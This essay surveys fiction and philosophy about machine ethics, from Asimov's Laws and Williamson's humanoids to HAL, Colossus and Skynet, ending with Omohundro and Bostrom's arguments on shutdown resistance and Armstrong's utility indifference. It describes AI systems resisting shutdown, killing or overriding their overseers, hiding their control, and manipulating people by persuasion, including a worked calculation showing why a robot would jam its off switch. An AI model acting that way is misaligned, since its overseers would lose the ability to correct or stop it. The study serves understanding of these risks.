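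Byerley later leads a world government in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), when large computers called the Machines plan the economy. Small problems appear, such as a company making too much steel and a canal falling behind schedule. Calvin works out that the Machines are causing these problems deliberately to remove their political opponents from influential jobs. The Machines have extended the First Law to humanity as a whole, so they may not harm it or let it come to harm.

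The Machines protect themselves because they think humanity needs them, so survival is an instrumental goal for them, whereas Speedy's makers gave him a drive to protect himself. The Machines harm their opponents as little as they can, and they hide their control because it would hurt people to know that they no longer run their own affairs. Byerley is horrified that the Machines are in charge, but Calvin is pleased.

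In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robots Daneel and Giskard state the duty to protect humanity as a Zeroth Law, which takes priority over the First. Giskard, who can read and adjust minds, allows a plot that will slowly make the Earth radioactive, because he thinks humanity will flourish if it has to settle the Galaxy. He cannot be sure he is right, and the uncertainty destroys his brain.

Giskard reached the Zeroth Law by reasoning, not programming, which seems to support Kant. But Hume could accept this, because Giskard already cared about people and reasoned only about what that care required. The ending also suits Hume's view, since the conclusion Giskard reached so carefully was too weak to withstand his older inhibition.

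The Zeroth Law weakens the First Law's protection of individuals, since it may require a robot to kill an innocent person to prevent a predicted harm to humanity. Daneel admits in *Foundation and Earth* (1986) that in practice the robots could never decide what would injure humanity, because a human being is a concrete object and "Humanity is an abstraction."

The Laws protect only those whom a robot counts as human. Robots on the planet Solaria have instructions that only people with a Solarian accent are human, so they can attack anyone else. In "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), the robots George Nine and George Ten leave biology out of their definition of a human and conclude that they are the best examples. They expect to rule the Earth while still obeying all three Laws.

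### Compelled, self-controlled or good?

The Laws are an inherent restraint because they work inside the robot, without guards or threats. The robot may or may not agree with them. If Calvin is right about resentment, every robot is full of anger that the First Law suppresses. Calling the robot "self-controlled", in Aristotle's sense, would then give it too much credit, since it never makes the effort itself.

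Most of the robots give little sign of this anger. Robbie, the nursemaid in Asimov's earliest robot story, saves a little girl's life by what EBSCO's summary calls "instant, unthinking action". Speedy apologises at the end of his story, and a robot in "Catch That Rabbit" is miserable about failing at its job. They look more like Aristotle's temperate people, who have no bad appetites to overcome, although Aristotle thought people become temperate through their own actions and these robots were built that way.

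Frankfurt's test is whether an agent would keep its restraint if it could get rid of it. Elvex, a robot in Asimov's "Robot Dreams" (1986), comes close to answering that question. He dreams that the first two Laws have vanished and the Third requires only that a robot protect its own existence. In the dream, a man demands freedom for the robots, and Elvex is that man. Calvin destroys him immediately after hearing this. Elvex has done nothing wrong while awake, but he seems to have a wish that the Laws prevent him from acting on and perhaps even from noticing. On Frankfurt's account, such restraint is not really his own.

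Daneel is the opposite case. In *Robots and Empire* he can imagine life without the Laws only as a permanent form of the discomfort he feels when a decision takes too long. This resembles Luther's inability to do otherwise, but Luther was bound by what he cared about, whereas Daneel mentions discomfort. In *The Naked Sun* he describes a conflict between the Laws as an overload in the circuits, the robot's equivalent of pain. If pain restrains a robot, it is somewhat like the robot that doesn't steal because it fears the scrapyard, except that its punishment is internal.

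Daneel also spends centuries patiently helping people. Avoiding pain seems unlikely to explain all of that, so he probably does care about them. Watson's objection to Frankfurt still applies, though, because the scientists who built Daneel could have installed his approval of the Laws along with the Laws.

### A robot who asks for freedom

The strongest criticism of the Laws draws on one of Asimov's own stories. "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) follows Andrew, a household robot with a gift for woodcarving. Little Miss, the family's younger daughter, helps him win the right to his earnings and then his legal freedom, but he goes on obeying the Laws. He replaces his metal body with one that looks human. Finally, he arranges for his brain to decay so that the world will accept him as a man, and he dies at two hundred.

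In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson uses this story to argue that the Laws are a poor basis for machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that follow moral principles. Her argument depends on whether a machine has moral standing, meaning that others must take its interests into account for its own sake.

Suppose that it does. Anderson goes through the features that philosophers have thought necessary for standing and checks each against Andrew:

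- Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer required the capacity to suffer or feel pleasure. Andrew says that he enjoys carving, and he quivers when he realises that he cannot defend himself.
- Kant required self-consciousness. Andrew asks a robot surgeon to operate "Upon me".
- Michael Tooley held that nobody can have a right to something without being able to want it. Andrew tells a judge that he wishes for freedom, and the judge rules in his favour on almost exactly this ground.
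- Tibor Machan required moral agency. Andrew finds inventive ways to satisfy the Laws, which Anderson takes as a sign that he acts intentionally and could have acted otherwise.

Mary Anne Warren added emotion to a similar list of requirements. Andrew shows little emotion, but Anderson gives this less weight because strong feelings often stop people from behaving well. In the story, for example, most legislators refuse to accept him out of "emotional antipathy". Anderson concludes that Andrew meets most or all of the requirements, and that laws that make him a slave are therefore immoral.

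For the case where the machine has no moral standing, Anderson draws on Kant's view of animals. Kant thought that people owe animals nothing directly but should still treat them kindly, because someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people. In one scene, bullies order Andrew to undress and then to take himself apart. The Second Law obliges him to obey, and he can't resist without risking an injury to them, which the First Law forbids. When a man comes to rescue him, the bullies start to insult the man. Laws that leave a humanlike machine open to such treatment are therefore bad for people even if the machine has no standing, so Anderson rejects the Laws in either case.

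Critics could reply that the Laws apply only to robots and don't permit humans to do anything. Anderson (2007), in the journal version of *Asimov's “three laws of robotics” and machine metaethics*, concedes this, but says that without further principles it is natural to read the Laws as giving permission. Such principles could be added, as in the story, where campaigners win a law against orders that would harm a robot. That law would largely answer the Kantian half of the argument, which also relies on a claim about human psychology that a scene in a story can't establish. It would not answer the other half, because a robot that has to obey everyone is still a slave, even if no one may injure it.

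The evidence for Andrew's moral agency is also weaker than the rest. The best example is his own death. He argues that saving his body would kill his hopes, so the Third Law lets him die. This shows that he can interpret the Law freely but not that he can break it, though being free to interpret it may be enough for moral agency.

In *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, Anderson (2011) suggests that machines like Andrew could be more ethical than most people. She recommends starting with programs that only advise humans, since this doesn't require first settling the programs' own moral standing. For the ethical principles, she prefers the approach of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, any of which may give way to a stronger one. Ross offered no method for deciding which duty is stronger, but Anderson hopes a machine could learn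 one from experts' judgments about particular cases. In a later discussion of the project, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues describe the goal as ethical agents that do not depend on "preloaded hierarchical laws".

### Servants who want to serve

Andrew's masters wronged him partly because he wanted to be free. A manufacturer might try to avoid this by building a robot that loves its work and never wants anything else. The company in Asimov's stories did something similar. Its old robots on Mercury call every human "Master", and Powell says their makers gave them "good, healthy slave complexes" when it looked as if Earth would ban robots.

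The American philosopher Steve Petersen has defended the idea of robots that serve willingly in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) and *Designing People to Serve* (2011). He assumes that the robots are persons in the full moral sense, which makes his task harder. Suppose someone builds a robot that finds deep satisfaction in doing laundry. Nobody forces it to work, and stopping it would frustrate it. The design took away no earlier life or ambitions. If the builder had chosen other desires, a different robot would have existed, so this one can hardly complain that it would have been better off with them. Human beings did not choose their basic desires either. Evolution gave them a love of sugar and of their children, and they don't regard their pleasure in these things as false.

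The obvious objection is that the same reasoning would allow someone to engineer human babies who long to do laundry. Petersen replies that it is surprisingly hard to say what would be wrong with that. He thinks the few good explanations, such as interference with a person who would otherwise have grown up differently, do not apply to a robot built from scratch.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They discuss the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which wants diners to eat it and recommends its own shoulder. They also imagine a conscious space probe whose makers gave it a longing to dive into the Sun. If these creatures matter as much as humans do, their enthusiasm makes the situation worse, because they fail to see what their own lives are worth. Schwitzgebel and Garza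 argue that anyone who makes such a being should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those that suit its maker.

The probe is easier to object to than the laundry robot. Someone can enjoy washing clothes without thinking her life is worthless, so a demand for self-respect might not rule out Petersen's robot, though the demand for freedom would. A preference for laundry is more the robot's own if it has tried other things than if it cannot imagine an alternative. Petersen could answer that many contented people never examine their deepest desires, and nobody thinks their parents wronged them. But parents who needed a cleaner, and so deliberately raised a child who could never want to leave home, would be open to criticism even if the child was happy.

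In *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019), Bartek Chomanski grants that willing servants might be a benefit overall, and that on some accounts they could be fully autonomous. But he argues that their makers cannot design a person to be obedient without showing the vice of manipulativeness. Petersen's point that the robot would not otherwise exist does not answer this criticism, since a person can act from a bad attitude without leaving anyone worse off. But the criticism concerns the builder's character more than any wrong done to the robot. Adam Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025) that the robot is wronged, because designing a being with moral status to serve violates its autonomy even when it serves gladly.

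Neither side would approve of Andrew's treatment. His makers meant him to be a servant, but a manufacturing accident allowed him to develop other interests, and the Martin family gave him books and time to pursue them. He had roughly the freedom that Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend, and he used it to ask a court to release him from ownership.

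## Williamson's humanoids: protectors that cannot be stopped

In "With Folded Hands", by the American writer Jack Williamson, people lose their freedom to robots. The story appeared in 1947 in Astounding Science Fiction, which had printed Asimov's Three Laws five years earlier. Its main character, Underhill, sells androids in a small town. When one of these big, clumsy machines clears away an uneaten dinner, he can halt it by slowly repeating "Stop, stop!" Then a rival firm opens a showroom staffed by small black robots that call themselves humanoids. Their rule, the Prime Directive, is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

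The humanoids start by offering free trials. One of Underhill's salesmen gets a humanoid and quits because it told him he doesn't have to work any more. A customer wants a refund on an android bought last week. The bank refuses Underhill another loan, and a humanoid asks him to sign over his property in return for its service. He answers that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, but the humanoid says the Prime Directive makes this impossible.

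The humanoids take guarding people from harm to include guarding them from risk. When Underhill drives through a stop light, a humanoid tells him that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. Nearly everything people do carries some risk, so the humanoids take over the jobs, then the tools and sports, and they fit Underhill's house with doors that only they can open. They also count unhappiness as a harm, so when people hate living like this, the humanoids operate on their brains to make them happy.

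Each step has a reason behind it, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to object to an early step, probably the one that expands harm to include risk. A guard who counts every risk as a harm, and counts nothing in favour of taking one, will never have a reason to stop. Tangent Online's *Dimension X*, a review of the 1950 radio version, describes the humanoids as taking their slogan much too seriously. The novelist David Brin, in *Jack Williamson*, thinks they betray people by doing exactly what they were told. Brin is closer to the truth, because the humanoids could take the slogan less seriously only if they had some other value to weigh against safety, and they have none. They constantly disobey people, though, so they are following their directive only if guarding outranks obeying. The slogan doesn't settle which comes first, but the humanoids clearly act as if guarding does.

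### Why the inventor cannot recall them

Underhill's lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. On the planet Wing IV he discovered a new physical force, which other people used to make weapons that killed most of the population. He built the humanoids to prevent another war. One great brain on Wing IV controls them all. Sledge expected somebody to try to seize it for conquest, so he made it impossible for any human, including himself, to change the directive. When he saw what the humanoids were doing and tried to alter it, they stopped him. He has been running from them for nearly fifty years.

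Sledge's safeguard stops both a tyrant who wants an army and an inventor who wants to correct a mistake. Ulysses similarly told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders, but he also told them when to untie him. Sledge set no end to his restriction, and he imposed it on everyone else as well as himself.

With Underhill's help, Sledge builds a weapon that can strike the brain from 109 light years away. It fails because the humanoids have already found a defence. Sledge collapses, they operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, no longer believing he ever invented anything of the kind. Underhill hurriedly assures the humanoid driving him home that he is happy too, and sits with his hands folded because he has nothing left to do.

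Williamson's humanoids have built-in restraint, yet nobody can stop them. They call themselves incapable of crime, and one explains that they cannot injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another." They obey without being threatened and could not be bribed. If their directive only prohibited things, a humanoid could obey it perfectly by standing still. But it also gives them a task, which they carry out everywhere just as reliably. People would have more freedom if the humanoids were lazy or corrupt. Asimov's Speedy stopped short of the selenium because a second drive opposed the first, whereas nothing inside the humanoids opposes the wish to protect.

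Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* compares the directive with the Three Laws and finds the same basic points in both, except that Williamson doesn't explicitly include self-preservation. The humanoids defend their central brain anyway, because they couldn't guard anyone without it. The First Law also places preventing harm above obedience. Most of Asimov's early robots are easier to live with because they deal with one danger at a time and have a narrower idea of harm. The humanoids share a mind that never sleeps and knows what is happening on many worlds.

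### A crib in the mountains

Williamson explained the story's origins in McCaffery (1991), *An Interview with Jack Williamson*. He wrote it soon after the atomic bomb had made him and many others fear that well-intended inventions might turn out disastrously. It grew from an unfinished story about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand heat, cold and radiation that would kill a man. When he looked at the fragment, he noticed how inferior people were to machines in many ways. In his notes, he described the theme as a perfect machine that would prove perfectly destructive.

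Williamson connected the story with his childhood only much later. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers. His father built a crib, and she kept him in it. He said the experience gave him "a deep seated distrust of benevolent protection", made worse because he loved the people frustrating him and could not hate them.

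Williamson had been through two periods of psychoanalysis and may have been inclined to explain his work by his infancy, so the bomb and the fragment are firmer evidence. The crib is still a good illustration of the problem. His mother was right about the danger, since the floor was mud and scorpions did crawl across it, but Williamson complained that she kept him in the crib too long. A child outgrows the need for that much protection, but the humanoids have no concept of people growing up.

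### What a good life would have to be

The humanoids promise "safety and happiness" as if the two always went together. But safety is an odd thing to value above everything else, because people mostly want it so they can do other things. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit divided theories of well-being into those that base a good life on pleasure, those that base it on getting what one wants, and those that base it on a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. Such lists often include self-direction.

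One scene shows how differently these theories would treat Underhill. Before the humanoids reach his house, he mends the sagging screen on the kitchen door with a hammer and nails, and he is whistling by the time he finishes. He likes working with his hands and once hoped to build power plants.

If safety is all that matters, the humanoids should take away a man's hammer because he might hit his thumb, no matter how much he enjoys using it.

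A machine that aimed at pleasure would let Underhill keep the hammer, at least until it found something he enjoyed more. That could be euphoride, a drug in Williamson's sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), that removes people's worries and much of their memory. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a machine that could give anyone any experience they liked. It could make Underhill feel that he was mending a door when there was no door. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not merely feel as though they were doing them.

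If a good life instead consists of satisfied preferences, whether a humanoid should have mended the screen depends on what Underhill wanted. If he wanted a mended screen, a humanoid could do the job better, but if he wanted to mend it himself, the humanoid should leave him alone. Surgery is a problem for this theory, because a machine could satisfy all of a person's preferences by removing the difficult ones. After his operation, Sledge seems to want nothing that he lacks. Defenders of this view can reply that his earlier preferences should count, and by that standard the operation was a disaster, since he wanted above all to stop the humanoids.

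On the last view, it matters that Underhill noticed the screen, decided to fix it and chose how to do it. A machine that valued self-direction would help when he asked, let him do a bad job, and not operate on Sledge. It could still do damage without forbidding anything, as when Underhill's daughter gives up her music because she will never play as well as the humanoids. It would also need some limit on the freedom it allowed, since Sledge's neighbours used theirs to build the weapons that destroyed them. Williamson told McCaffery that he thought total freedom could be as destructive as total control.

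### Mill's automatons

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against competent adults only to prevent harm to others, and that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason. Sledge's wish to prevent war passes this test, and so does stopping Underhill when he drives through cross traffic, but taking his hammer does not. The ban on human drivers is harder to judge. If humanoids hardly ever crash, every human driver exposes other people to an avoidable risk, and Mill might have had to support the ban on public roads.

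Mill had two main reasons for his principle. He thought people usually understand their own interests better than officials do, and he thought people develop judgment and character by making choices. The humanoids weaken only the first reason, because they have sharper senses than Underhill and experience from many planets. On the second, Mill imagined "automatons in human form" that could build houses, grow corn and say prayers, and he thought replacing even ordinary, imperfect people with them would be a great loss. By this argument, more capable humanoids do more harm, because they leave people with fewer reasons to choose for themselves.

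*Paternalism* means interfering with people for their own good without their consent. Mill allowed it for children and allowed something close to it for adults. In his example, someone may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain and the man understands it, others may only warn him. Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) distinguishes *soft* paternalism, which interferes with choices that are not really voluntary, from *hard* paternalism, which overrules informed, voluntary choices.

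The humanoids practise hard paternalism but describe it as soft paternalism. They tell Underhill that Sledge had a brain tumour and was deluded in believing he had invented them. This lets them treat any objection as a symptom, however well informed the objector is. Soft paternalism therefore protects people only if somebody other than the protector can check who is competent.

Some philosophers accept hard paternalism within limits. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly points to evidence that people often choose poor means to their own ends, as smokers who want long lives do, and she would ban cigarettes. But she requires that a ban serve the person's own long-term goals and do more good than harm. Underhill is not mistaken about his goals when he picks up the hammer, so even Conly would have grounds to let him keep it. Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that paternalism is wrong because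 it substitutes one person's judgment for another's on matters that are properly the other's to decide. On this view, the humanoids insult the people they protect even when they benefit them and treat them politely.

### A machine that asks permission

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is about an artificial mind built to satisfy people's own values rather than keep them safe. Hanna, who runs a games studio, creates CelestAI to manage an online world based on *My Little Pony* and gives it the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". She also forbids CelestAI to alter anyone's mind or copy it into the game without that person's consent.

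This would spare Sledge his operation. It would also give Underhill a better life than the humanoids do, because CelestAI fits each world to the person who lives there. David, a student who enjoys intellectual puzzles, gets a system of magic to investigate. Underhill could have power plants to build and sagging doors to repair.

The consent rule gives CelestAI a reason to become extremely persuasive. It knows its players well enough to choose the right argument for each one and make it when they are most likely to agree. As people leave for the game, life outside gets worse, which makes the rest easier to persuade. CelestAI later takes the Earth apart to build more computers. It never breaks Hanna's rules, and by the end nobody can stop it either.

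Residents who value independence can have a good deal of it, but they cannot choose a future without ponies, and they may have agreed mainly because CelestAI understood them so well. Mill's principle is hard to apply here because CelestAI mostly uses persuasion, which Mill allowed. A benevolent machine with this much power might still leave people largely free, as Iain M. Banks's Minds usually do, but it would have to care about their freedom, and neither directive requires that.

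### Noticing and caring

One objection is that a competent servant would notice that people hated the result. Richard Loosemore makes a version of this objection in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), about an imaginary machine that is supposed to make people happy and forces a pleasure drug on them while they protest. He argues that an intelligent machine would check this plan against everything else it knew about happiness and find an enormous contradiction, and that a machine unable to do so would reason too poorly to outwit anybody.

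Rob Bensinger's essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013) gives the usual reply, that a machine could understand perfectly what its makers meant and have no desire to do it. Hume's view of motivation allows this. The humanoids know that people object to them, since they tell Underhill not to fear their power and they operate on objectors. They treat hatred as information about the patient's condition and never as a reason to doubt the directive.

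Loosemore's argument is strongest for a machine that is trying to promote happiness in the ordinary sense of the word and knows it might have misunderstood the word. For such a machine, protests would be evidence of a mistake. The humanoids also use the word, but they pursue whatever the brain on Wing IV counts as happiness, and what people mean by it doesn't change that goal. If they had cared what Sledge intended, his attempt to change the directive would have been the best evidence they could get, but they treated it as interference.

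People's approval is also poor evidence once the machine can produce it. Williamson first planned a tragic ending for *The Humanoids*, told from the viewpoint of people whom the robots had brainwashed into thinking they were happy. Campbell suggested a different ending, in which people develop psychic powers. In the published book, the scientist Clay Forester fights the humanoids and accepts them only after his mind has been altered. Kirkus Reviews found the novel more hopeful than the original story. Williamson told McCaffery that he had seen reviews in about fifty newspapers and that no two reviewers read the ending the same way. Forester's contentment doesn't settle which reading is right, because Sledge was also content after his operation.

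## HAL 9000, Colossus and Skynet: machines that resist being switched off

Williamson's humanoids defended their central brain because they could not guard anyone without it. Three computers in film also fight the people who try to disconnect them, though their reasons differ. HAL 9000 runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Kubrick wrote with Arthur C. Clarke. Colossus controls the American nuclear missiles in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). Skynet, another defence computer, has destroyed most of humanity in the future of James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991).

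### Why HAL kills the crew

HAL's ship is flying to Jupiter with two astronauts awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, and three in hibernation. HAL reports that a part in the antenna is about to fail. Bowman retrieves the part and finds nothing wrong, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames human error. The two men shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting him, but HAL reads their lips through the window. He kills Poole during a spacewalk, cuts off the sleeping astronauts' life support and refuses to let Bowman back on board. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory modules while HAL pleads with him to stop.

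One explanation is that HAL has broken down. He makes his mistake about the antenna before anybody threatens him, so fear of disconnection can't have caused it. But a fault explains that mistake better than it explains the murders, which he plans and carries out competently. If something in HAL broke, it damaged his beliefs or goals but not his ability to act on them.

Clarke preferred a second explanation, which he gave in his novel of *2001* and developed in the sequel. The mission's planners told HAL that its real purpose was to investigate an alien signal, and ordered him to hide this from Bowman and Poole. In the film *2010* (1984), based on Clarke's sequel, HAL's designer Dr Chandra says the order contradicted HAL's basic purpose of processing information without distorting or concealing it. Asimov's Speedy was also caught between two impulses and ran in circles, but HAL can end his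 conflict by killing the crew, since he then has nobody left to deceive. The 1968 film is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Just before he reports the fault, HAL tells Bowman that he has doubts about the secrecy around the mission, and Bowman dismisses them as part of a psychology test.

HAL offers two more explanations when he refuses to open the pod bay doors. In the dialogue quoted in Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?*, he first tells Bowman that the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." Then he says he knows about the plan to disconnect him and cannot allow that either. He may be loyal to the mission and need to survive to complete it. Or he may be afraid to die, as he seems to be when he tells Bowman he is afraid as Bowman starts pulling out the modules. In Clarke's novel, HAL has never slept, and so does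 not know that one can wake up again.

Loyalty and fear would lead HAL to act differently if the mission went better without him, as it does in *2010*. The crew need the old ship's engines to escape from Jupiter in a second ship, but HAL, whom Chandra has repaired, wants to stop the countdown. Chandra tells him that the old ship, with HAL aboard, will be destroyed if the countdown continues. HAL continues it and thanks Chandra for telling him the truth. This HAL evidently values something more than his own survival, but he has been repaired and the sequel was written fourteen years later, so his choice is weak evidence about the HAL who begged Bowman to stop.

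### Could HAL be guilty?

In the chapter *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), republished by the MIT Press as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett considers whether a court could hold HAL responsible. He begins with a 1981 case from a Japanese factory, where a robotic arm pushed a repairman into a machine that crushed him. Nobody would charge the arm with murder, because murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind. In law, this depends on a person's purposes, beliefs or negligence. It doesn't require remorse or any other feeling, so a killer who feels nothing is no less guilty.

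Dennett thinks some real computers already have simple purposes and beliefs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, and Dennett credits Deep Blue with the win because none of its programmers found the winning moves. But Deep Blue cannot do anything morally wrong, because it deals only with the chessboard and cannot even consider cheating.

A responsible agent also needs what Dennett calls higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires. Frankfurt used a similar idea to define a person. Dennett finds signs of this ability in HAL's remark that he can't rid himself of a suspicion about the mission, since HAL must have noticed the thought and tried to put it aside. The same ability makes deceit possible. HAL may or may not mean it when he assures Bowman that he still has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission,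 but Dennett argues that only a mind capable of insincerity could mean it.

Finally, HAL would need to know enough about human life to understand what he was doing to people. Dennett requires only a "modicum" of this understanding, because we blame many people who have little sympathy for others. He thinks a computer would in practice have to acquire it through something like a childhood, since programmers would need hundreds of person-centuries to code it by hand.

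HAL appears to meet all these conditions, so Dennett considers the excuses that courts accept from people. HAL might be insane, if the strain of the mission upset whatever states function as his emotions. Or his training might amount to brainwashing. Dennett's test for brainwashing is whether someone can still think for himself and change his mind in response to reasons and new evidence. The only sign of a problem he sees here is HAL's mistake about the antenna, and he gives it little weight because any intelligent machine has to take shortcuts that sometimes lead to errors.

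HAL's reaction to the mistake is more telling. When he learns that his twin on Earth disagrees with him, he says that only human error could be the cause. By Dennett's test, this counts against holding HAL responsible, but it doesn't settle the matter, since many people who can't admit a mistake are still responsible for what they do.

The last excuse is self-defence. Dennett says that if he had to defend HAL in court, he would argue that Bowman's attack was assault rather than murder, since Bowman doesn't destroy the memory modules he removes and someone could put them back. But HAL might not know that he could recover, and might reasonably think he was fighting for his life. This defence works better for the attack on Poole than for the killing of three sleeping people.

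Dennett adds that HAL may have believed the mission would fail without him, and asks what a person would do if they thought the mission mattered more than anything else. That belief makes HAL's conduct understandable, but a jury would be unlikely to excuse a human officer who killed three sleeping colleagues for the good of a secret mission. Dennett does not decide whether HAL is to blame. Some of the blame also belongs to the officials who ordered HAL to deceive the crew, as Chandra complains in *2010*.

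### Colossus does its job

Colossus doesn't malfunction or receive contradictory orders. Charles Forbin designs it to control the missiles without human error or panic, and seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy can tamper with it. Like Sledge, who made the humanoids' directive impossible to change, Forbin has protected his machine against everyone, including himself.

Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. When the two alarmed governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. The two machines then act as one. Forbin's colleagues try to overload Colossus, and it has them shot. When technicians secretly disarm the missiles, it detonates two warheads in their silos. At the end of the film it announces to the world that "the object in constructing me was to prevent war", and that it has succeeded.

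Colossus has good reason to resist being disconnected. War would become possible again without it, so any machine that wanted above all to prevent war would resist too, even if it had no fear of death. But Colossus kills thousands of people along the way, which a machine that cared about people's safety would count as a failure. It will burn a town because it counts only war as harm, whereas the humanoids made people miserable because they counted nearly everything as harm.

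Preventing war doesn't explain everything Colossus does. In the same speech it promises to end famine and disease and to build more machines for the pursuit of truth and knowledge. Ending famine might help to keep the peace, but the pursuit of knowledge looks like a goal that Forbin never gave it. Colossus also says that people will eventually love it, although its job of controlling missiles gives it no obvious reason to care about that.

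### Skynet and its terminators

The two Terminator films give different accounts of why Skynet starts its war. In the first, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, says that the military trusted its new computers to run everything, and that Skynet came to see all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side." Nobody had done anything to Skynet, but its task was defence, and it seems to have widened the idea of an enemy much as the humanoids widened the idea of harm.

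In the second film, Skynet learns very quickly and becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet fires its missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russians will fire back and kill its enemies at home. The operators' attempt to switch it off gives it a motive that it didn't have in Reese's account. But neither film explains why Skynet wants to stay on. It might value its own existence as a final goal, or it might still be trying to carry out its defence task and regard its operators as attackers.

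The terminators are simpler. Skynet sends one back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor before she gives birth to John, who will lead the human resistance. Reese warns her that it feels no pity, remorse or fear and will not stop until she is dead. It loses an eye, its flesh and finally its legs without showing hesitation.

In the second film, the adult John has captured a terminator of the same model, reprogrammed it and sent it back to protect himself as a boy. It is as strong, as knowledgeable about weapons and as indifferent to damage as the first, but its task is now to keep John alive. Watching them together, Sarah reflects that it will never leave the boy, get drunk and hit him, or say it is too busy for him. The relentlessness that terrified her in the first machine makes this one a better guardian than any of the men she has known.

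So the terminator's skill and persistence do not determine its goal, which is what the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect. Its lack of inner conflict is also neither good nor bad in itself. Doubt might have led a hired killer to let Sarah go, but it might also have led a bodyguard to abandon John. The films make it look easy to replace one goal with another, but whether that is easy is a separate question from whether skill and goals can vary independently.

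The protector also lets itself be destroyed. Its chip could help somebody build Skynet, so at the end of the film it asks Sarah to lower it into molten steel, and it ignores John's order to stay. It can't do this alone because it has a rule against terminating itself, but the rule doesn't stop it from asking someone else to do it.

### The chess robot and the plug

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that machines might resist shutdown without malfunction, fear or anything like a military task. His example, in a conference paper (Omohundro, 2008), was a chess-playing robot. In the transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he says that unless people design such a robot very carefully, it will try to stop them from unplugging it, because it can't play chess when it is off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from Omohundro's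 website, gives the robot's goal as winning as many games as possible against good players.

An example with invented figures shows how the argument works. Suppose the robot wins five games a day and would win 5,000 more after today if nobody unplugged it. There is a 10% chance that its owner will unplug it for good tonight. The robot can spend today playing, or jamming its switch to reduce that chance to 1%.

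| | Play today | Jam the switch today |
|---|---|---|
| Wins today | 5 | 0 |
| Chance of running after tonight | 90% | 99% |
| Expected wins after today | 4,500 | 4,950 |
| Total expected wins | 4,505 | 4,950 |

Jamming the switch gives the robot 445 extra wins. More generally, let *V* be what the machine expects to achieve by staying on, *q* the chance of shutdown if it does nothing, *r* the smaller chance if it resists, and *c* what it gives up by resisting. Resisting is the better choice whenever (*q* − *r*)*V* is greater than *c*. Here (*q* − *r*)*V* is 0.09 × 5,000, or 450 wins, and *c* is 5. The programmers never gave the robot a wish to survive, and it would melt itself down if that won more games. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands this logic, although adults in his audiences have stood up and screamed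 at him.

Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the paper in which he also stated the orthogonality thesis. His *instrumental convergence* thesis is that some instrumental goals would help an agent across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is survival, since even an agent that places no value on its own existence would often want to exist in order to achieve its final goals. Others include keeping its final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

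Bostrom added some qualifications. The agent's goal has to extend into the future, and the agent must be more likely to achieve that goal if it continues to exist. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue its goal. HAL's twin on Earth couldn't take his place, because it can't fly the ship. Bostrom also disliked Omohundro's word "drives", because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and might struggle against. He pointed out that filling in a tax return is useful for most people's goals, but nobody has a drive to do it.

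That distinction separates two of the readings of HAL. If HAL is protecting the mission, he protects himself as a means to completing it, and he could do so without fear. His begging in his last scene must come from either real fear or a calculation that begging might work.

### Removing the gain

Giving a robot a goal that it can finish may not remove its reason to resist being switched off. A robot that wants to win one game has less reason to jam its switch once it has won. But Bostrom describes a machine that wants only to make 32 paperclips and, having made them, keeps acquiring resources to check that there really are 32. It never has a reason to stop as long as checking has no downside for it and there is some tiny chance of a mistake.

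Another remedy keeps the robot's job the same but changes its score for being shut down. Suppose the programmers credit the robot with 5,000 wins if its owner unplugs it, the same number it would have expected from staying on. If it plays today, its expected score is now 5 + 4,500 + 500 = 5,005. If it jams the switch, its expected score is 4,950 + 50 = 5,000, so it would lose a day's chess and gain nothing. Stuart Armstrong proposed a method of this kind, called *utility indifference*, in 2010.

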